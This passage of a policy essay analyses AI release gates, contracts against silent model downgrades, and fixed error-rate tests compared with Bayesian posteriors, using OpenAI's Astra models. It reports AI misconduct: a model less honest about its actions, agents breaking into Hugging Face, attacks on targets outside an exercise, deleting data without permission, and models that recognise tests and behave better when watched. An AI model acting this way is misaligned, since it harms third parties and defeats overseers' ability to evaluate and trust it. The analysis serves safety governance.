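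The regulator defined non-compliance as behaving like an ordinary classifier, a random guesser or any mixture of the two. It charged a fee of 15 and capped licences at 250. It used 300 images to find the closest non-compliant distribution, then began adding up the evidence. The more robust classifier's licence grew to the cap, while the ordinary classifier's licence never recovered the fee. Most of the difference came from images with an unusual background, such as water birds on land.

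This test favours the method because the regulator had a model of the behaviour it wanted to exclude. A classifier that relied on the background in some other way might not meet the regulator's definition of non-compliance.

The third experiment simulated a fairness rule under which a model's rates of positive predictions for two groups had to differ by less than 60 percentage points. The regulator compared the predictions for one person from each group at a time, so it didn't have to list every unfair distribution. The licence grew when the two predictions agreed and shrank when they differed, at a speed that depended on a betting strategy the provider could choose.

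The licence excluded non-compliant providers but also some compliant ones, because two predictions can differ by chance even when a model treats both groups alike. In the simulation, where one group had a positive rate of 10%, the predictions differed in 60% of pairs at a gap of 52.5 points, so providers with gaps between 52.5 and 60 points complied but could not make a profit. Singh and colleagues found that providers with a gap of 50 points might also stay out and that providers began to enter at 45 points. At 50 points the predictions differ in 58% of pairs, so the licence probably grew too slowly to cover the fee.

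### Contracts that discourage later downgrades

A release gate tests one system, but the provider may later serve customers another. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) examined the terms of six AI providers and found no contract that required the provider to keep a model stable or announce changes. Four of the six offered fixed versions in documentation that they can change at any time.

Providers also have a financial reason to switch to a cheaper model. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) points out that a provider with a flat subscription fee saves money by lowering quality, while one that charges by the token gains from longer answers. The provider chooses the quality after the customer has agreed to pay, and the customer can't see the choice. This differs from a release gate, where the system is already finished and the developer knows its quality.

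*Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that paying for results can fail to make a provider use its better model when customers are free to leave. The paper compares two older models from the AI company Anthropic on a software benchmark. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61% of the time at a cost of 27.03 per attempt, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 50% of the time at a cost of 8.05. If the customer pays for each success and leaves after the first, the provider receives exactly one payment whichever model it uses. Each success costs the provider an average of 44.3 with the better model and 16.1 with the cheaper one, so it prefers the cheaper one however large the payment is.

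Paying only if every task succeeds doesn't work when the customer leaves after the first failure, because the provider never gets paid and has no reason to spend more on the better model.

Velasevic and colleagues derive the contract that works for every permitted rule for leaving and has the lowest maximum payment. When the customer leaves, it pays a fixed amount if the record of successes and failures is at least as likely under the promised model as under the cheaper one. Otherwise, it pays nothing. For any rule for leaving, the amount must be at least

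extra cost of the promised model / difference between the two models' records.

The difference is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of records. If the customer can leave after one task, the extra cost is 18.98 and the difference is 11 percentage points, so the payment must be at least 172.5. This is more than six times the cost of running the better model once, because the record of a single task is weak evidence of which model produced it.

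An honest provider would go unpaid 39% of the time if the customer left after one task. The contract can reduce this risk by withholding payment only when the evidence against the provider is stronger, but the payment then has to be larger. Requiring stronger evidence starts to shift the burden of proof from the provider to the customer, whereas at a release gate the developer has to show that its system is safe.

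Velasevic and colleagues also designed a contract to make a provider prefer Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By their calculations, it discouraged substituting any other Claude model on the leaderboard. These results come from benchmark scores and costs, so they don't show how real providers would respond.

Checking quality costs money too. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) describes contracts that let the customer start with a cheap check, such as the length of an answer, and pay for a closer inspection only if the first result warrants it. Inspection can still use up the whole benefit. In one of the paper's examples, good work is worth 2 to the customer and costs the provider 1, but confirming its quality costs another 1.

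In theory, a customer could reduce this expense almost to zero by inspecting very rarely and promising an enormous payment when an inspection goes well. Saig and colleagues consider this unrealistic and study contracts that rule it out. A regulator that relied on rare audits and huge penalties would have a similar problem, since a developer can't pay more than it has.

Most customers can't demand such contracts. *Teaming Up with AI* predicts that if a few providers come to dominate the market, only users with enough market power will be able to negotiate payment by results. A regulator could protect smaller customers by making continued checks a condition of approval, but then it or the provider would have to pay for testing for as long as the system was on sale.

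## Should an AI release gate fix error rates or report probabilities of safety?

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and later that month shelved the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after safety tests. Neither decision followed from a test with a fixed error rate.

### How OpenAI decides what to release

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, and company leadership approves or rejects the recommendation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, describes the steps:

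1. OpenAI runs automated tests and compares the scores with levels it chose in advance. A score at such a level indicates that the model may have reached a dangerous capability.
2. It collects further evidence, such as attacks by human experts and tests by outside organisations.
3. It makes a "holistic judgment" about whether the model has crossed the threshold.
4. It decides whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable, considering the scale and probability of harm, and documents its reasons.

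The first step resembles an approval test, but the third lets the company depart from the scores. The framework's rules for accepting risk don't include a false approval rate.

OpenAI treats a model as having crossed a threshold if it can't rule that out. It did this with Astra's hacking ability in August 2026 (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). This policy puts the burden of proof on safety, as an approval test does, but "rule out" has no fixed meaning without an error rate. Suppose a model never misbehaves in 500 trials. A model that misbehaves 0.5% of the time would also never misbehave in 8% of such tests. So the result rules out a 0.5% rate if the regulator accepts a 10% chance of error, but not if it accepts only 5%.

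OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, gives 95% confidence intervals for some results. These intervals show how precisely a test measured a failure rate, but not how often OpenAI would release an unsafe model, which also depends on how the company uses the measurements to decide whether to release a model.

GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor at being honest with users about what it had done and at asking permission before continuing with tasks, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont, 2026). OpenAI gave no number for the bar in either report, so outsiders can't work out how likely an equally unsafe model would be to pass.

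Government testing has not supplied the missing error rate. The UK's AISI tested Astra and reported how often it misbehaved, but OpenAI made the release decision. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that called for a voluntary framework giving the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so the public can't tell whether it includes an error rate.

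### Does the developer know whether its system is safe?

Deterrence works on applicants that know their product is bad. OpenAI knows much more about its models than outside testers do. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with Astra and could read its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) on only two of them.

But OpenAI was often unsure too. In August it couldn't tell whether Astra had reached its "Critical" level of hacking ability, and it needed further tests to conclude that Astra had. It was planning to release GPT-6.1 in October until its researchers raised concerns. OpenAI also found that Astra's chain of thought reveals less about misbehaviour than earlier models' did, so developers may be losing one of their main sources of private knowledge.

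A developer that is unsure whether its system is safe is hard to deter, like a drug company with a lucrative market. If the test costs $1 million, release is worth $1 billion and a safe system has an 80% chance of passing, the developer would apply even if it thought its system had only a 1 in 800 chance of being safe.

A developer can also run the test privately before submitting a model. Suppose it has 20 unsafe versions of a model, each with a 5% chance of passing. If it tests them all, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. If the regulator then uses the same questions and the model answers them the same way, that version will pass again. With new questions, its chance of passing is back to 5%. A fixed error rate therefore requires a supply of test questions that developers haven't seen.

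### What does failing cost?

Safety measures have delayed OpenAI's work and increased its computing needs. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reports that it paused some training for two weeks after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and that it delayed parts of Astra's development and release. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%.

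Most of this spending does not deter unsafe submissions. Monitoring a released model costs the same whether or not the model is safe, so it reduces the reward for releasing safe and unsafe models alike. Weeks spent improving safeguards make a system safer, but a developer that skips this work doesn't spend that time.

A company that runs its own gate may lose almost nothing by submitting a system it knows to be unsafe, because the system would stay unreleased whether it failed or was never submitted. OpenAI lost an October release when GPT-6.1 failed, but it would have lost the same release by withdrawing the model before the tests.

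An outside regulator could make failure costly with a waiting period instead of a fine. Suppose a developer could repair its system quickly but has to wait a month after failing to reapply. If the delay costs it $60 million in profit, the wait deters it about as well as a $60 million fine, without requiring it to have the cash. That is enough to deter a developer that knows its system is unsafe from taking a 5% test for a $1 billion release. However, the wait does little to deter a company that has no safe system to submit later.

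### Would the rule bind?

OpenAI's leadership can reject its safety group's advice, and the company can revise its rules. On 18 August 2026 it said it was rewriting its safety framework (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). Two weeks later, it announced that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release under the Preparedness Framework. The revision may make the rules stricter, but an applicant that can rewrite the test has not committed to it. Safety policies across the industry commonly allow for updates, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

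By shelving GPT-6.1, OpenAI showed that it will sometimes reject its own product, but not that a rule would hold when leadership wanted to break it.

A fixed error rate could still be useful inside a company. The team that builds a model knows which shortcuts it took, and it spends time and computing power on the tests. A safety group could therefore act as the regulator and the team as the applicant. But exceptions quickly weaken the rule. If a test has a size of 0.1% and leadership overrules 1% of rejections regardless of merit, an unsafe system's chance of release is about 1.1%. If release is worth $1 billion, the expected payoff from submitting an unsafe system is about $11 million, far more than the cost of a $1 million test.

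Shared rules might be harder to abandon than a company's own. A company can revise its own framework at will, but to relax a shared standard it would have to persuade its rivals or break a public agreement. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, proposes a starting point for industry-wide safety standards.

### Few developers, but many versions

The case for complete deterrence in drug approval depends on a large supply of bad products that companies could submit. Bates and colleagues cite an estimate of 30,000 abandoned drug candidates for every drug that enters the final stage of trials. Only a few companies can build the most capable AI systems, so a looser release gate could not attract thousands of new applicants.

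Each company nevertheless has a ready supply of unsafe candidates, because every model exists in less safe versions before its safety training is finished. The gate then affects how much safety work a developer does before it applies. Suppose this work costs S and raises the chance of passing from α to β. The developer prefers the safe version if

(β − α)R > S.

If a release is worth $1 billion and the test has 80% power and a 5% size, the developer would spend up to $750 million on making the system safe. Reducing the size to 0.1% raises this limit only to $799 million. If an unsafe version had a 70% chance of passing, the limit would be $100 million. For most developers, the test's ability to tell safe versions from unsafe ones therefore matters more than whether its size is just below C/R. The deterrence condition matters when making the system safe would cost more than the developer's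 limit, because the developer would then rather submit the unsafe version than fix it.

### Systems that recognise a test

A drug can't detect that it is in a trial, but an AI system may recognise a test and behave better than it would in normal use. In the earlier example, a system that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 0.1% chance of getting through 6,905 trials without a failure. If it recognises some trials and always behaves safely in them, its chance of passing is much higher:

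| Share of trials the system recognises | Chance that it passes |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| 50% | 3.2% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 99% | 93% |

A regulator that knew the share was 50% could restore the 0.1% size by doubling the number of trials. If it can't put an upper limit on the share, the worst-case size is 100% no matter how many trials it runs.

Apollo found that 41% of Astra's samples mentioned being tested at one setting, and 51% at a higher one. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, given this awareness and the short testing period. The awareness may not have changed Astra's behaviour much. In one large simulation, OpenAI found that Astra had 53% fewer serious incidents than its predecessor, and 57% fewer after excluding cases in which either model mentioned being tested. But the second figure still includes any cases in which a model recognised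 a test without writing that down.

Awareness of being tested can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. AISI placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises, where it sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated. If it attacks only targets it believes are fake, the test overstates the danger, and a gate based on that test would reject safe systems.

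Small changes to a test can affect its results more than chance does. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. A stated error rate applies to one version of the instructions, but customers will write their own.

### What a probability of safety can add

The size of a test set from C/R does not depend on how much harm an unsafe system would do. Two systems with the same testing costs and expected revenue face the same gate, even if one drafts letters and the other controls a power grid. A regulator with a posterior probability of safety can require a higher one for the second system. OpenAI's framework already takes the size of possible harms into account, covering risks such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

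Posterior probabilities can also combine different kinds of evidence. Bates and colleagues list this as a strength of Bayesian methods, which can merge analyses by investigators with different data and priors. They note that conventional methods struggle to combine several p-values or confidence intervals. E-values partly overcome this difficulty, because a regulator can multiply e-values from independent tests and still have a valid measure of evidence. But they don't account for an expert's doubts about whether the tests are realistic.

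A Bayesian can include such doubts in the calculation. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that an unsafe system would recognise every trial and pass, and a 90% chance that it would behave as usual and pass the 6,905 trials 0.1% of the time. An unsafe system then has about a 10% chance of passing. If a safe system passes half the time, a pass lowers the probability that the system is unsafe from a prior of 50% to 17%. Without the 10% doubt about recognition, it would fall to 0.2%. More trials can't bring an unsafe system's chance of passing below 10%, so the regulator would learn more from finding out whether systems can recognise its tests.

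The same reasoning applies to safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's framework requires a similar written justification, which must include foreseeable conditions under which it might stop being valid but need not include a level of confidence. Suppose a safety case rests on three claims: that the tests cover the dangerous uses, that the system behaves the same way in practice and that the safeguards work. If the regulator is 95% confident in each claim, it can be at least 85% confident that all three are true, even if the claims are related, because the doubts add up to at most 15%. To reach 99.9%, the doubts would have to total no more than 0.1%, which is a demanding standard for claims about new technology.

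Rare catastrophes are a weaker argument for reporting posterior probabilities than they might seem. OpenAI simulated 54,218 coding tasks and did not find Astra acting on a broader harmful plan, its most serious category, in any of them. A system that did so once in a million tasks would have a 95% chance of the same clean record. Suppose Astra was equally likely beforehand to be such a system or one that never acted on such a plan. The clean record would only lower the probability that it was the dangerous one from 50% to 49%, so the posterior would come almost entirely from the prior. A fixed-size test that approved Astra on this record would have a size of 95%, meaning it would approve the dangerous system 95% of the time, which makes it useless as a gate. A regulator needs other evidence to say more about such risks, such as how well the developer can contain a system that misbehaves.

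### One test result, two kinds of gate

OpenAI's simulation also shows how the two approaches can disagree. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's 54,218 tasks for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission. Suppose that a regulator treats each flag as a real failure and the tasks as independent, and calls a system unsafe if it fails at least once in 1,000 tasks. Suppose also that the test costs $1 million. (OpenAI did not use such a rule, and it cautions that the simulation is not a direct measure of safety outside the company.)

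A system at the limit would have 54 flags on average, and 34 or fewer about 0.22% of the time. If release is worth $1 billion, the test's size has to be below 0.1%, so the regulator can allow at most 32 flags and rejects Astra. If release is worth $100 million, the size can be almost 1%, so the regulator can allow up to 37 flags and approves Astra.

A Bayesian regulator needs to specify what a safe system looks like. Suppose it assumes that safe systems fail once in 2,000 tasks and that half of all submitted systems are unsafe. Safe systems are about 35 times as likely as unsafe ones to produce exactly 34 flags, so the probability that Astra is unsafe is 2.8%. Whether that is low enough depends on the harm:

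| Gate | Most flags allowed | Decision on 34 flags |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed size, $1 billion release | 32 | Reject |
| Fixed size, $100 million release | 37 | Approve |
| Posterior, harm of a bad approval equals benefit of a good one | 39 | Approve |
| Posterior, harm is 100 times the benefit | 32 | Reject |

The fixed-size gate gets stricter as the market grows, regardless of the harm, while the posterior gate gets stricter with greater harm and does not depend on market size.

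The rule that allows 39 flags approves 99% of safe systems, compared with 85% for the rule that allows 32. But the looser rule also approves 1.9% of systems at the limit. In the $1 billion market, that chance is worth $19 million, so a developer that knew its system was unsafe would pay $1 million to try. If harm equals benefit, the stricter rule is better once the looser one attracts more than about seven unsafe systems for each safe one. A handful of companies seem unlikely to submit that many unsafe systems unless they can submit version after version. If the harm is 100 times the benefit, the stricter rule is better with as few as one unsafe submission for every 14 safe ones, and the Bayesian regulator in the table chooses that rule anyway.

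### Who chooses the prior?

A developer that reports the probability that its own system is safe has a reason to choose a favourable prior. With Astra's 34 flags, the choice has a large effect:

| Prior probability that the system is unsafe | Posterior probability that it is unsafe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 21% |
| 99% | 74% |

Publishing the strength of the evidence, here 35 to 1 in favour of the safe system, would let readers apply their own prior. But that figure also depends on how often safe systems are assumed to fail. If the regulator assumed one failure in 5,000 tasks instead of one in 2,000, the same 34 flags would favour the unsafe system by about 85,000 to 1, because a safe system would be expected to have far fewer. A prior that covers many possible failure rates avoids this reversal, but someone still has to choose how much weight to give each rate, whereas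 the fixed-size gate needs only the limit.

People may also disagree about what a result means. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, disputes OpenAI's view that some of Astra's better behaviour is good news about the model, and suggests it may be a warning sign. A cleaner record may not reassure someone who suspects that a model is hiding its intentions. Choosing different prior odds can't settle that dispute, because the two sides disagree about how an unsafe model would behave in the test.

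A regulator could set its own prior before it sees the system, based on how earlier models behaved after release. It could also use a range of priors and approve a system only if the posterior is acceptable for all of them. With priors from 10% to 90%, the probability that Astra is unsafe ranges from 0.3% to 21%, so a regulator that tolerated at most 5% would reject it. Singh and colleagues draw on the theory behind this approach, which represents uncertainty by a set of probability distributions instead of one. Their regulator applies it to the evidence that non-compliant systems would produce, so it doesn't have to decide how likely each kind of system is.

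### Combining the two

A regulator could announce that it will release no system that fails a fixed-size test, and that it may also veto a system that passes if other evidence makes the posterior probability of safety too low. A veto can only lower an unsafe system's chance of approval, so the test still deters developers of unsafe systems. The regulator has to commit only to rejecting systems that fail. The veto would hurt developers of safe systems. If the regulator vetoed one in ten of the safe systems that passed, their approval rate in the example would fall from 85% to about 77%.

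The posterior could also guide decisions after approval, such as how closely to monitor a system or who may use it. OpenAI has already used staged access. It planned to offer Astra's advanced hacking abilities first to a small group of testers and later to more users. But staged access can weaken the gate if it is open to systems that fail the test, because the deterrence condition has to cover every reward that depends on the evidence. Suppose a test for a $1 billion release costs $1 million, and an unsafe system has a 0.1% chance of passing. The regulator also gives some rejected systems a limited release worth $50 million, and an unsafe system has a 5% chance of getting one. On average, the owner of an unsafe system would gain $1 million from the full release and $2.5 million from the limited one, so the cost of the test no longer deters them.

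A regulator can also choose the test's size to limit the share of approvals that are bad. For drugs, Bates and colleagues recommend a limit of about 25%, because rejecting an effective drug usually does more harm than approving an ineffective one. For AI systems that could cause a disaster, approving an unsafe system usually does more harm than rejecting a safe one, so a regulator might want a limit of 1%. If each trial costs $145 and a release is worth $1 billion, a 25% limit requires about 8,130 trials without a failure, and a 1% limit requires about 11,040. A system that fails once in 10,000 uses would pass the first test 44% of the time and the second 33%. If developers overestimate their chance of approval tenfold, the 1% limit becomes 10%.

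A regulator can safely use a looser test if it also monitors real use, provided that failures are visible and the public can tolerate a few. Suppose the regulator allows a system that passes its test to earn $10 million over its first 20,000 tasks, then withdraws it if it has failed more than eight times. A system that fails once in 1,000 tasks has about a 0.2% chance of avoiding withdrawal, so approval is worth about $12 million to its owner instead of $1 billion. At $145 per trial, requiring about 3,300 trials without a failure would deter the owner, compared with 6,905 for an immediate full release. A system that fails once in 10,000 tasks would pass the shorter test 72% of the time instead of 50%, and the regulator would later withdraw only about one in 4,000 such systems. This design can't be used where a single failure would be catastrophic, because the regulator would learn the system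 was unsafe only after the harm was done.
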